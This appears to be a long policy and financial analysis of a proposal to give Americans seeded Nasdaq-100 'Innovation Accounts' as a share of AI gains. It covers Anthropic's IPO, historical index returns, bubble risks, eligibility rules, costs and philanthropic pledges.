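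A little of the early gain reached index holders, because Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Amazon had invested $13 billion. Black Enterprise, citing Fortune, reported that nearly $17 billion of Amazon's roughly $30 billion in net income for the first quarter of 2026 was a paper gain on Anthropic. But Amazon and Alphabet are each worth trillions, so a $1,000 account's share of the two stakes would come to only a few dollars.

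Quick entry to the index lets holders share in a new company's growth sooner, but it also means the fund buys shares while investors are still excited about the debut. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 and then recovered. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reported a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest stock market debuts, in which more than half of the companies' shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. SpaceX dropped nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The damage to an account would be small, since a $1,000 account would lose $10 if Anthropic made up 2% of the index and lost half its value.

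### Gains that go to users, other industries and other countries

If AI lets someone prepare a will for $20 when a lawyer would have charged $500, that person gains $480 without owning any shares. This weakens Cannon's complaint that people without shares face AI's downsides and have no claim on its upside, because many of them will pay less for things they need even though they have no legal claim. But cheaper legal work and software won't do much for someone who has lost a job and spends most of their money on rent and food.

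Companies that use AI may profit more from it than companies that sell it. Some of them are in the Nasdaq-100, including Walmart and the hotel company Marriott. But the index excludes banks, which may profit from automating their paperwork, and companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, such as some hospital chains. Neither the Nasdaq-100 nor the S&P 500 includes privately owned businesses. If AI makes a family-owned accounting firm twice as productive, investors in these indexes benefit only through what the firm pays for software.

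The index also misses most foreign companies. The main Nasdaq-100 fund had about 95% of its money in US companies at the end of June, according to Equibles' *QQQ · Invesco QQQ Trust, Series 1 ETF* (2026). It includes ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. But it leaves out TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, and Alibaba, which develops some of China's leading AI models, because both list their American shares on the New York Stock Exchange. A global index fund would be a better way to own them.

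### Expected profits are already in the price

New buyers may not earn an unusual return even on the profits that reach companies in the index. Suppose a share will be worth $200 in a year if AI succeeds and $100 if it disappoints. Investors think the outcomes are equally likely and want a 10% return for taking the risk. The average value is $150, so they will pay $150 ÷ 1.10, or about $136. A buyer at that price makes 47% if AI succeeds and loses 27% if it disappoints.

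Now suppose that before the accounts open, everyone becomes sure that AI will succeed. If investors still want a 10% return, the price rises to $200 ÷ 1.10, or about $182. When AI succeeds, the new account holder makes 10%. The extra gain goes to whoever owned the share when its price rose.

To expect high returns from technology shares, a supporter therefore has to believe that other investors are underestimating AI, not just that AI will transform the economy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could reasonably believe this, because today's share prices would probably be much higher if investors expected profits to grow a thousandfold. But this is a bet against the judgment of most investors, and the account holders might not share the supporter's confidence.

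The forward price-earnings ratio, a common measure of how much optimism is in share prices, divides those prices by the profits that analysts expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500's technology sector, it fell from above 32 in October 2025 to 17.1 in early November 2026, slightly below the 17.9 for the whole index, according to CNA. The sector's shares were still up about 11% for the year, so the ratio must have fallen mainly because analysts raised their profit forecasts.

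That makes the shares look cheap only if the forecasts are right, and many forecasts depend on companies continuing to spend heavily on data centers. The Federal Reserve was more worried. Its November financial stability report found that share prices remained high partly because of enthusiasm for AI, and that the ratio for the S&P 500 was well above its historical median, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed's List of Financial Risks* (2026).

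### Would the shares pay out when jobs disappear?

The insurance argument for the accounts depends on technology shares rising when people lose their jobs to AI. A call-center worker, for example, might earn $40,000 a year and have a $5,000 account.

In one case, her employer replaces the call center with AI, the leading developers keep their prices high, and technology profits grow much faster than investors expected. The index doubles, and she gains $5,000, or an eighth of a year's pay. But the gain may come years before her employer lays anyone off, because shares rise when investors learn that profits will be higher. If she had already withdrawn and spent the gains, she would have only the original $5,000 in the account when she lost her job.

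In the other case, several developers offer AI that handles calls about equally well, and they undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running it. Her employer replaces her sooner because the AI is so cheap, and competition forces it to pass the savings on to its customers. The developers can't recover what they spent, so they order fewer chips and rent fewer data centers. The index falls 40%, which reduces her account to $3,000, and if she can withdraw only gains, she gets nothing. Some of what she buys is cheaper, but people who kept their jobs get the same lower prices.

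There is good evidence that customers will pay a lot for AI. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. A price war among developers wouldn't necessarily make the index fall, because the index also includes their suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its partners include Amazon and Google. While computing is scarce, those suppliers can charge high prices even if the developers can't. The chip index doubled in the first half of the year, which fits this pattern.

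But suppliers can count on that money only if the developers keep earning or raising enough to pay them. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, but it went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, so it is in no immediate danger. However, it competes with Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, which can all afford a long price war.

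AI can also hurt companies already in the index. The Nasdaq-100's software companies lost more than 15% in the first half of 2026, while the index as a whole gained nearly 20%. A likely reason is that investors expected AI to let customers replace some of the software they were paying for. A programmer laid off by one of those companies would have benefited from owning chipmakers as well, which is an argument for an index over shares in a single employer or industry.

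Then in early November the S&P 500's technology sector had its biggest one-day fall in more than six years. Investors feared that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would slow spending on data centers. Unemployment was still low, so the fall had little to do with whether AI was taking people's jobs. An account holder laid off that week would have had less to withdraw.

The first case seems somewhat more likely over the next few years, because demand for AI is growing quickly and the companies that supply the computing are well placed to profit from it. The second becomes more likely over a decade or two, as high profits attract competitors and chip production catches up with demand. If Nordhaus's estimate holds for AI, users will end up with most of the value.

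## What returns could account holders expect?

Cannon's figure of 21% a year is accurate for the past decade. With dividends reinvested, the Nasdaq-100 returned 21.15% a year over the ten years to 30 September 2026, according to Invesco's *ETF QQQ quarterly outlook report* (2026). Her arithmetic is also right, including the gain of about $28,600 on the $5,000 seed. But savers have to buy a fund that tracks the index, and Invesco's, which charges 0.18% a year, returned 20.89%. The difference would have cost the holder of a $1,000 account about $145 over the decade. The fee is also above the 0.1% limit for Trump Accounts, so a program that copied that limit would need a cheaper fund.

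The dates used to measure returns affect the result more than the fee does. The index peaked in early October, less than two weeks before Fortune published Cannon's article. By 4 December it had fallen about 14%, to 26,895, according to *Schwacher Wochentag in New York* (2026), a market report from the German site finanzen.net. A saver who invested $1,000 at the end of September 2016 would have gained about $5,800 by the end of September 2026, then lost roughly $800 of that over the next two months.

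### Ten years at lower rates

The return is lower over a longer period. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Nasdaq 100* (2025) reports that the Nasdaq-100 has returned 15.0% a year since 1995, compared with 11.1% for the S&P 500. Invesco reports 11.1% a year for the Nasdaq-100 since March 1999, a year before the dot-com bubble burst. The later start lowers the yearly return by almost four percentage points.

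For the index to return 21% a year again, its companies' profits would have to grow to about 6.4 times today's level in ten years, or investors would have to pay more for each dollar of profit. Dividends add little, since the fund yields only about 0.5%.

Professional forecasters expect much less from US shares. In late 2025, J.P. Morgan forecast 6.7% a year for large US companies over the next 10 to 15 years, Goldman Sachs 6.5% over ten years, and Vanguard about 4% to 5%. These forecasts are for the broad market and could be too low. Forecasters also expected single-digit returns a decade ago, but an S&P 500 fund made 15.16% a year in the ten years to June 2026, according to MyPlanIQ's *Invesco QQQ Trust Series I* (2026). *Trump Accounts are now available for kids* (Ma, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 has averaged 10% to 11% a year over 30 years.

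| Yearly return | Basis for the rate | Ten-year gain on $1,000 | Ten-year gain on $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Nasdaq-100, past ten years | $5,727 | $28,637 |
| 15% | Nasdaq-100 since 1995 | $3,046 | $15,228 |
| 10% | S&P 500 over 30 years, low end | $1,594 | $7,969 |
| 7% | Slightly above J.P. Morgan's forecast | $967 | $4,836 |
| 5% | Ten-year US government bond | $629 | $3,144 |
| −8.06% | Worst ten years for the Nasdaq-100 fund since 1999 | −$568 | −$2,842 |

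NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* reports that ten-year government bonds yielded around 5% on 4 December. If shares return 7% a year, an account holder who invests $1,000 and takes all the risk of a technology index would have only $338 more after ten years than someone who put the same amount in the bond and reinvested the interest at 5%.

### Inflation and tax

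Inflation would offset part of any gain. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation was 3.8% in late November, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). If inflation stayed at that rate for ten years, the $967 gain at 7% would be about $355 after inflation. If inflation averaged the Fed's 2% target instead, the gain would be about $614.

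The Nasdaq-100 fund returned 16.69% a year after inflation in the ten years to 29 October, according to Total Real Returns (2026), a website that adjusts fund returns for consumer prices. A $1,000 account would have gained $3,682 in 2016 dollars.

Tax applies to the whole gain, including the part that only offsets inflation. In an ordinary investment account, a middle-income holder would usually owe 15% federal tax on long-term gains, or $145 on the $967 gain, and keep about $1,822 of the $1,967 balance. Under Trump Accounts rules, someone in the 22% income tax bracket who cashed out before age 59½ would usually owe 32% of the entire balance, including the seed money, and keep about $1,338.

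### Cashing out every two years

Cannon would let holders withdraw their gains every couple of years, but they would give up more growth the better the market does. If P is the seed and r is the yearly return, five two-year withdrawals add up to 5P[(1 + r)² − 1], while an untouched account gains P[(1 + r)¹⁰ − 1] over the same ten years. At 21%, the withdrawals from a $1,000 account total about $2,320, or 41% of the untouched gain. At 10% they total $1,050, or 66%, and at 7% about $725, or 75%.

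The smaller total may still be the better choice for someone with expensive debts, and money withdrawn before a crash is safe from it.

Payments would be very uneven. Nasdaq (2026) publishes the index's return for each calendar year, excluding dividends. Based on those returns, a holder who started with $1,000 at the beginning of 2018 could have withdrawn $365 at the end of 2019, $869 in 2021, $31 in 2023 and $501 in 2025. Someone who started a year earlier could have withdrawn $302 at the end of 2018, $1,036 in 2020, nothing in 2022 and $630 in 2024. If the program let holders withdraw only gains, a worker with the second account who lost a job in December 2022 could not have withdrawn any of the $849 in it.

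### When the index fell

According to A Wealth of Common Sense, the Nasdaq-100 had only five losing years from 1995 through 2025, counting dividends, but it lost more than 30% in each. Three came in a row, from 2000 to 2002.

The index fell 82.9% between 27 March 2000 and 7 October 2002, which would have reduced a $1,000 account to $171. It did not regain its peak until November 2015, more than 15 years after the fall began. These figures come from Dow Jones Market Data, cited in *The dot-com bubble peaked 25 years ago this week* (Adinolfi, 2025).

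Someone who bought the Nasdaq-100 fund at its peak in March 2000 would still have had a large loss ten years later. The price fell from $117.88 to $48.16 at the end of March 2010, a loss of 59% before dividends, according to Convex Trade's *Nasdaq 100 ETF (QQQ) in 2010*. MyPlanIQ's figures, which include dividends, show that the worst 15-year period since the fund began in 1999 returned 0.38% a year, enough to turn $1,000 into $1,059. Over the worst 20-year period, the money doubled, though inflation would have offset much of the gain.

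Investors in 2000 were right that the internet would change the economy. Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet, briefly became the world's most valuable listed company, but Adinolfi reported that its shares were still below their dot-com peak in March 2025. The index recovered sooner because it kept adding newer companies. A similar recovery would help an account holder who can wait 20 years, but it could come too late for one who needs the money in year three.

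The 2022 decline would have been much easier to wait out. Not counting dividends, the index lost 32.97% that year and gained 53.81% the next, so an account that began 2022 with $1,000 would have had $1,031 by the end of 2023.

A program could reduce the risk of investing the whole seed at a market peak by spreading it over several years. According to Total Real Returns' yearly figures, $1,000 deposited at the start of 2000 would have shrunk to about $402 by the end of 2009, after inflation. If the program had instead deposited $100 at the start of each year, adjusted for inflation, the holder would have finished with about $1,022. Spreading deposits usually lowers the return when shares rise steadily, because some of the money is invested later. For people with no other savings, the reduced risk seems worth the lower return.

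### Are AI shares still too expensive?

Even after the autumn's losses, it is unclear whether AI shares are in a bubble, meaning that their prices are far above what future profits can justify. In November, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly about 20% below its October record, The Business Times reported. It fell 2.6% on 4 December, partly because of a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue goals. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM US, told NDTV Profit that the AI bubble was deflating, not bursting.

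The research firm Capital Economics was among the gloomier forecasters before the fall. In September it expected the bubble to start bursting in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). Realtid's *AI-bubblan kan spricka* (2026) reported that the firm's economist James Reilly forecast the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,250 and drop 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027. He pointed to a cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio close to its dot-com peak and to a wave of companies selling new shares. He also expected the biggest data-center builders to spend more cash in 2027 than they take in.

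Researchers at Cambridge and London Business School put the probability that US shares were in a bubble at the end of September at up to 97%, higher than at the 2000 peak. They used AI models to read nearly 800,000 articles from the past 170 years of The Economist and measure how strongly they warned of speculation. McGeever (2026), in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, reports that the articles implied a 20% chance of a crash within six months on average, but crashes followed only about 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings did tend to precede weak Nasdaq returns over the next one to two years. This is a bad sign for account holders hoping to withdraw gains in 2028, but it is little guide to returns by 2036.

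Official warnings have also come early. In October 2025, the Bank of England called share valuations "comparable to the peak" of the dot-com bubble, according to Castanet's *Is there an AI bubble?*. Even after this autumn's fall, the Nasdaq-100 is about 5% higher than in early December 2025.

On the other side, Goldman Sachs calculated in November 2025 that the seven largest technology companies had a median price-earnings ratio roughly half that of the seven largest companies in the late 1990s, according to CBS News' *Should you worry about an AI bubble?*. The strategist Ed Yardeni still gave his optimistic scenario a 70% chance this September, down from 80%. Invesco describes the sell-off as a "reset", though it earns fees from people who stay in its fund. Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth, told CBS News that investors might have underestimated AI, and that nobody has enough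 information to say whether prices are too high or too low.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare share prices with different measures of profit. The cyclically adjusted ratio uses average profits over ten years, so it looks high whenever profits have recently soared. McGeever reports that the S&P 500 traded at 19.5 times the past year's profits at the start of December, in line with its 30-year average. If AI profits last, this one-year ratio is the better guide and shares are not especially expensive, but the ten-year ratio is better if a temporary rush to build data centers has inflated profits.

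Investors seem to have serious doubts about some of those profits. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron cost only 4.35 times its estimated 2026 earnings, the lowest ratio in the Nasdaq-100, according to finanzen.net. If earnings held steady at that level, they would add up to the share price in less than four and a half years, so investors must expect them to fall sharply.

Whether they do depends on what customers will pay for AI. The Economist estimates that AI needs about $3 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 for the planned data centers to earn normal returns, as Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (2026) reports. That is about 90 times what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, but its revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year, so the target is not absurd. Another concern is that AI companies depend heavily on one another for money.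 More than half the investment flowing into AI firms comes from other AI firms, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*

A crash soon after the accounts opened would reduce long-term gains even if growth then returned to normal. If shares fell 21% in the first year, as Reilly forecast for the S&P 500 in 2027, and then rose 7% a year for nine years, a $1,000 account would gain about $452, compared with $967 if shares rose 7% in all ten years. Technology indexes could easily fall further than the S&P 500, as they did after 2000.

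### The gains in weeks of pay

The median full-time worker in the United States earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, or $62,400 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At a 7% annual return, ten years of gains would equal about four days' pay on a $1,000 account and four weeks' pay on a $5,000 account. At 10%, the gains would equal six to seven days' pay on the smaller account and six to seven weeks' pay on the larger one. It would take a 21% return for the $5,000 account to gain roughly half a year's pay.

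Wages will rise during those ten years too. If they grew 3.5% a year, the four weeks' pay would shrink to less than three.

About half of unemployed people in 2025 had been looking for work for ten weeks or more, and the median worker would lose $12,000 in pay over ten weeks. A $5,000 account left untouched for ten years at 7% a year would hold $9,836. That would cover most of the lost pay at today's wages, and more than half after a decade of wage growth. Together with unemployment benefits, it could get many people through an ordinary period of unemployment, provided they can withdraw the seed money as well as the gains. A holder who withdrew the gains every two years would get only about three days' pay each time.

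Cannon's figures of $6,000 and $29,000 assume an annual return of 21%. She concedes that these amounts would not replace a lost job. At a 7% return, the gains would be about a sixth as large.

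## Who would qualify, what it would cost and who would pay

Cannon calls eligibility the hardest design question. She considers whether to give every adult an account, exclude wealthier households, or start with workers in industries where unemployment has jumped.

### An account for every adult

Accounts for every adult would cost about $270 billion at $1,000 each and $1.35 trillion at $5,000 each, though Cannon does not give the second figure.

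Her count of adults is about right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 274.9 million civilians aged 16 and over in March 2026. That figure includes eight or nine million 16- and 17-year-olds and leaves out around five million soldiers, prisoners and nursing-home residents. If "every American" means every citizen, the number of adults falls to about 245 million and the cost to $245 billion, or $1.23 trillion with the larger seed.

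A permanent program would also need money for the roughly four million people who turn 18 each year. That would add about $4 billion a year at $1,000 each, or $20 billion at $5,000.

Small accounts are expensive to run for their size. If record-keeping cost $10 per account per year, the total would be $2.7 billion a year, and each $1,000 account would lose 1% of its value to the charge. That rate is more than five times the 0.18% fee on Invesco's Nasdaq-100 fund. On a $5,000 account, the same $10 would be 0.2%.

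Universal accounts are attractive mainly because nobody has to prove they qualify. Their main drawback is that much of the money would go to people who already own stock, which is what the program is meant to provide. If 58% of adults own stock, as Gallup found, they would receive about $157 billion of the $270 billion.

### A limit on household wealth

Cannon estimates that limiting the accounts to households with less than $500,000 in wealth would cover about 70% of Americans and cut the cost to $190 billion. With the larger seed, the cost would be $950 billion.

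The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks households what they own and owe, roughly supports the 70% figure. In 2022 the median household was worth about $193,000, and a household needed about $660,000 to be in the richest quarter, so a $500,000 limit would have fallen near the 70th percentile. House and share prices have risen since then, so the proportion below $500,000 is probably somewhat lower now.

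The survey counts households, but the accounts would go to adults, and wealthier households are more likely to contain a couple. If the richest 30% of households had 2.2 adults on average and the rest had 1.9, only about 67% of adults would qualify, and the smaller accounts would cost about $180 billion.

Even with the limit, about 189 million adults would qualify by Cannon's estimate. Only about 113 million adults own no stock, so at least 76 million of those who qualified would already own shares. A lower limit would direct more of the money to people without shares, but it would also exclude some older people who own a house and little else.

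The definition of wealth matters as much as the limit. A retired cleaner with a small pension and a paid-off $550,000 house would get nothing, while a young lawyer earning $200,000 would qualify if student loans canceled out most of her savings. The Fed's survey counts retirement accounts as wealth but not traditional pensions. Under that definition, a teacher with a $700,000 pension could qualify, but an engineer with $700,000 in a 401(k) could not.

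A sharp cutoff would also give people near it a reason to rearrange their finances. With the larger seed, a couple worth $499,000 would receive $10,000 and a couple worth $501,000 would receive nothing. The program could instead reduce the deposit gradually as a household's wealth rises from, say, $400,000 to $600,000, but it would then need a fairly exact estimate of that wealth.

The federal government has no register of household wealth. Financial firms report the balances of individual retirement accounts to the IRS each year, but 401(k) plans generally don't report each worker's balance. Counties estimate house values for property tax, but those estimates can be years out of date and don't subtract the mortgage.

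One way around this is to ask applicants to declare their wealth and audit some of them. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, has a far stricter limit of $2,000 in countable assets for a single person, and officials check bank balances electronically. But it has about seven million recipients, and Cannon's limit would require checks on well over 100 million people. Even at $50 each, checking 190 million people would cost $9.5 billion, much less than the $80 billion the limit would save. A more serious problem might be that eligible people wouldn't apply, as has happened with the $1,000 deposit for children.

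The government could use tax records to enroll people without applications. Someone with $500,000 in savings paying 4% would earn $20,000 a year in interest, which banks report to the IRS. The program could enroll everyone whose reported investment income was below that level. This test would miss wealth in houses and retirement accounts, where many middle-class families keep most of theirs, but it would exclude many of the richest people at little expense. The government could also use an income limit, as Congress did for the relief payments of 2020 and 2021.

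Donors to the children's accounts have used an even rougher method, choosing recipients by ZIP code. According to *SpaceX, Musk Pledge To Donate Shares To Every Trump Account* (Pointer, 2026), the gifts from Michael and Susan Dell and from the investor Ray Dalio and his wife, Barbara, go to children in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000. SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell and her husband, Robert, chose ZIP codes with median family incomes of $57,000 or less, along with those where the census has no income data. Families don't have to submit bank statements, but half the families in an area with a median of $57,000 earn more than that, and a poor family in a rich area gets nothing.

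Automatic enrollment with an exclusion based on tax records is probably the best of these options for a quick start. It would include some people with valuable houses, but that seems a smaller mistake than asking 190 million people to document everything they own to receive $1,000.

### The unemployment trigger

Cannon's most targeted option uses NAICS codes, which federal agencies use to classify employers by industry. Workers in a sector would qualify if its unemployment rate reached 1.5 times its own average over the past ten years. If a sector's rate had averaged 4%, for example, its workers would qualify when the rate reached 6%.

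Dividing a sector's current unemployment rate by 1.5 gives the highest ten-year average at which its workers would qualify. To test the rule on past data, the table does this calculation with annual rates for 2009 and 2020 and monthly rates for October 2026. The 2009 and 2020 rates come from separate editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by industry, class of worker, and sex*, and the October 2026 rates come from the bureau's *Table A-14. Unemployed people by industry and class of worker* (2026).

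| Group and date | Unemployment rate | Highest average that qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, 2009 | 9.3% | 6.2% | Qualifies |
| Construction, 2009 | 19.0% | 12.7% | Qualifies |
| Manufacturing, 2009 | 12.1% | 8.1% | Qualifies |
| All workers, 2020 | 8.1% | 5.4% | Does not qualify |
| Construction, 2020 | 8.7% | 5.8% | Does not qualify |
| Mining and oil, 2020 | 11.3% | 7.5% | Almost certainly qualifies |
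| All workers, October 2026 | 3.9% | 2.6% | Does not qualify |
| Information, October 2026 | 6.4% | 4.3% | Too close to call |
| Professional and business services, October 2026 | 3.4% | 2.3% | Does not qualify |

A housing crash and a banking crisis would have set off the trigger in 2009, when national unemployment was nearly twice its average of about 5.0% over the previous decade. Laid-off builders and factory workers would have received shares under a program for people displaced by AI, although AI had not caused their layoffs.

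On annual figures, the country as a whole would not have qualified in 2020, even though the pandemic caused the sharpest job losses since the Depression. The national unemployment rate that year was only 1.3 times its ten-year average, which was still high, at 6.2%, because it included the slow recovery from the previous recession. Construction would not have qualified either, for the same reason. On monthly figures, the country would have qualified from April through July and then stopped qualifying. Cannon does not say whether she would use monthly or annual figures.

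The information sector is the most interesting case in 2026. It includes publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and some internet businesses, so AI could plausibly affect much of it. Its unemployment rate was 3.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and reached 6.4% this October. The sector would easily qualify if the threshold were based on those two years alone, but the ten-year average also includes the pandemic. A single year with unemployment five points higher than usual raises the average by half a point and the threshold by three-quarters of a point.

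Even a clear result would not show that AI was the cause. From 2023 to 2024, the number of unemployed information workers rose by 27,000, and film and sound recording accounted for 22,000 of the increase. Hollywood had cut production after the 2023 strikes. Unemployment in publishing, which includes software companies, fell slightly.

A better trigger would compare each sector with the rest of the economy. Construction's unemployment rate was 1.8 times the national rate in 2008 and 2.0 times in 2009, so most of the increase in construction unemployment reflected the general recession. The information sector's rate rose from 0.9 times the national rate in 2023 to 1.1 times in 2024 and 1.6 times in October 2026. That change is specific to the sector, although the October figure comes from a single month's survey and the change could have more to do with Hollywood than with AI.

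Who qualifies also depends on how narrowly the industry codes define each industry. In 2024, film and sound recording had 9.8% unemployment and would have qualified if its ten-year average was 6.5% or less. The information sector as a whole had 4.4% unemployment and would have needed an average below 3%. Using narrower industries would detect more cases where unemployment rises in only a small part of a sector, but it would also produce more false alarms, because the government estimates these rates from a household survey that reaches only a few people in each small industry.

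#### Occupations and first jobs

AI replaces particular tasks, and people who do the same tasks work in many industries. Suppose a health care sector has 10 million workers and usually has 3% unemployment. To reach the 4.5% threshold, another 150,000 people would have to be out of work. If the sector employed 200,000 billing clerks and AI replaced half of them, the rate would reach only 4%, and none of the clerks would qualify. But if film production collapsed, studio electricians and accountants would all qualify, whether or not AI could do their jobs.

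The government also publishes unemployment by occupation, as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation and sex*, so a trigger based on occupation is possible, but it would be harder to administer. Payroll and unemployment insurance records identify a worker's employer, which has an industry code, but most don't record the worker's occupation. Officials would have to rely on job titles, and a title like "operations associate" could describe many kinds of work.

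An industry trigger would leave out many people. The official industry rates cover private employees and put most freelancers in a separate category, so a self-employed illustrator would not count toward any sector's rate. The 647,000 people looking for their first job in 2024, nearly a tenth of all unemployed people, had no previous industry. Leaving them out is a serious gap because the clearest evidence of harm from AI is that employers are hiring fewer young workers.

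The trigger could also switch off while the harm continued. If a sector's unemployment rose from a steady 4% to 6.5% and stayed there, its workers would qualify in the first two years. By the third year, the higher rates would have raised the ten-year average to 4.5% and the threshold to 6.75%, so the workers would no longer qualify even though unemployment had not fallen.

#### Who would get the money, and when

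Cannon's wording suggests that everyone in a qualifying sector would get an account, including people who still had jobs. The October figures imply about 2.7 million private employees and job seekers in the information sector. Giving each of them $5,000 would cost around $13 billion, while limiting the accounts to the 171,000 who were unemployed would cost about $855 million. If the whole labor force had qualified during the deep recession of 2009, $5,000 accounts would have cost about $770 billion at a time when tax revenue was falling.

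One accidental advantage of opening accounts after layoffs is that the program would tend to buy shares in recessions, when they are often cheap. But a new account has no gains to withdraw, and by the time it does, most people will have found another job. Waiting for a layoff also defeats Cannon's purpose of getting returns compounding early. A layoff trigger makes much more sense for wage insurance or cash than for shares.

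The government could instead investigate individual layoffs. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers could ask the Labor Department to certify that they had lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer had moved work abroad. That program stopped accepting new groups in 2022. AI's role in a layoff would usually be harder to establish than the role of imports. Giving Innovation Accounts to everyone in a smaller group, such as all adults under 30 with low incomes, might reach more of the right people than either kind of test.

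### If the government borrowed the money

The federal government already runs a deficit, so it would borrow the seed money unless Congress raised taxes or cut spending. If the government borrowed $1,000 at the current ten-year rate of about 5% and kept borrowing to pay the interest, it would owe about $1,629 after ten years. At 4.5% it would owe about $1,553.

The public as a whole would gain only if the shares returned more than the government paid in interest on the debt. If the shares returned 7% a year, they would end up worth $338 more than the debt. At 3%, they would be worth $1,344. The holder would still have gained $344, but taxpayers would owe $285 more than the account was worth.

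With universal accounts of $1,000, the debt would grow from $270 billion to about $440 billion over the decade. With $5,000 accounts, it would reach about $2.2 trillion, and interest in the first year would be around $68 billion.

Taxes on the gains would recover only part of this. Even if the Nasdaq-100 repeated its 21% annual return, a 15% tax on a gain of $5,727 would raise $859, roughly half the $1,629 owed. The government would have to collect about 28% of the gain to break even.

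Investors demand a higher expected return on shares because shares can lose half their value. If the government borrowed to buy shares, it would still owe the full debt after such a loss. The higher expected return is therefore compensation for risk. If borrowing to buy shares reliably made the country richer, the government could do it without limit.

Even if the shares earned no more than the interest on the debt, the program could still help people with low incomes by redistributing money from richer to poorer taxpayers. Everyone would get the same deposit, but people with high incomes pay most federal income tax and would probably repay most of the debt.

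Large purchases might also raise share prices, which would benefit existing owners. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that moving $1 from bonds into stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. If that held here, $270 billion of purchases would add well over $1 trillion to share values, and most of that gain would go to people who are already rich. Other economists expect a much smaller effect. Spreading the purchases over several years would at least keep the program from paying inflated prices all at once.

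### Gifts promised and gifts delivered

Cannon would rather begin with philanthropy. Americans gave about $590 billion to all causes in 2024, and universal accounts of $1,000 would cost nearly half that much. Her $5 billion pilot seems much more feasible, because one couple has already given more than that to the children's accounts.

The Dells pledged $6.25 billion in December 2025, enough to give $250 to each of 25 million children, according to CBS News' *Michael Dell to donate $250 each to 25 million U.S. children*. Nearly 25 million children have received the money. The same sum would pay for Cannon's pilot with $1.25 billion left over, or give each US adult $23.

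Elon Musk's gift is mostly still a promise. He originally pledged one SpaceX share per child, as The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) reported on 19 October. In late November the pledge rose to two shares, one from SpaceX and one from Musk. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* valued the whole package, including Shotwell's separate gift, at about $18 billion.

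That value assumes around 70 million children receive the shares, but only those with active accounts qualify. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who qualifies for Elon Musk’s free SpaceX shares?* (2026) put the share price just above $127 and reported that the Treasury had not said how many accounts parents had activated. If a tenth of the children had active accounts, two shares each would be worth about $1.8 billion. The real figure should be higher, because parents have been claiming accounts quickly since that report. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027, when he becomes free to do so.

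SpaceX is creating new shares for its part of the gift, which makes every existing share worth slightly less. Musk owns about 38% of the company, so other shareholders, including anyone with a Nasdaq-100 fund, will bear about 62% of that cost.

Shotwell's gift of more than two million shares, worth over $250 million, is also due in December. Smaller gifts include about $75 million from the Dalios. Business Today reports that Frank Slootman, chairman of the software company Snowflake, and his wife, Brenda, will give $1,000 to every child in Montana born in 2023 or 2024.

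#### Anthropic's founders and its 5% fund

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. At the November offering price, the pledge was worth about $120 billion, less than half the cost of universal $1,000 accounts. The founders have not promised the money to accounts of any kind.

The only specific plan involving accounts so far is a gift from Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. CNA's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* cites an unnamed source and gives no amount. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that an Anthropic founder would donate over the following few weeks, but did not name Brown.

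Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, the day Fortune published Cannon's article. At the offering price, the fund's 5% stake would be worth roughly $55 billion, or about $75 billion if the 5% also covered shares the company may still have to issue. That would come to about $200 to $280 per US adult.

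Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above an undisclosed baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that these additions are discretionary, and that the company has not said who would be eligible for help or when the fund would pay out.

Anthropic mentions help with AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its 5 percent stock commitment, so something like Innovation Accounts would fit. The company wrote, "Given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed" (*Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, Hürriyet Daily News). But Anthropic would own the fund holding the shares outright, so the public would get nothing until the fund made a donation or payment.

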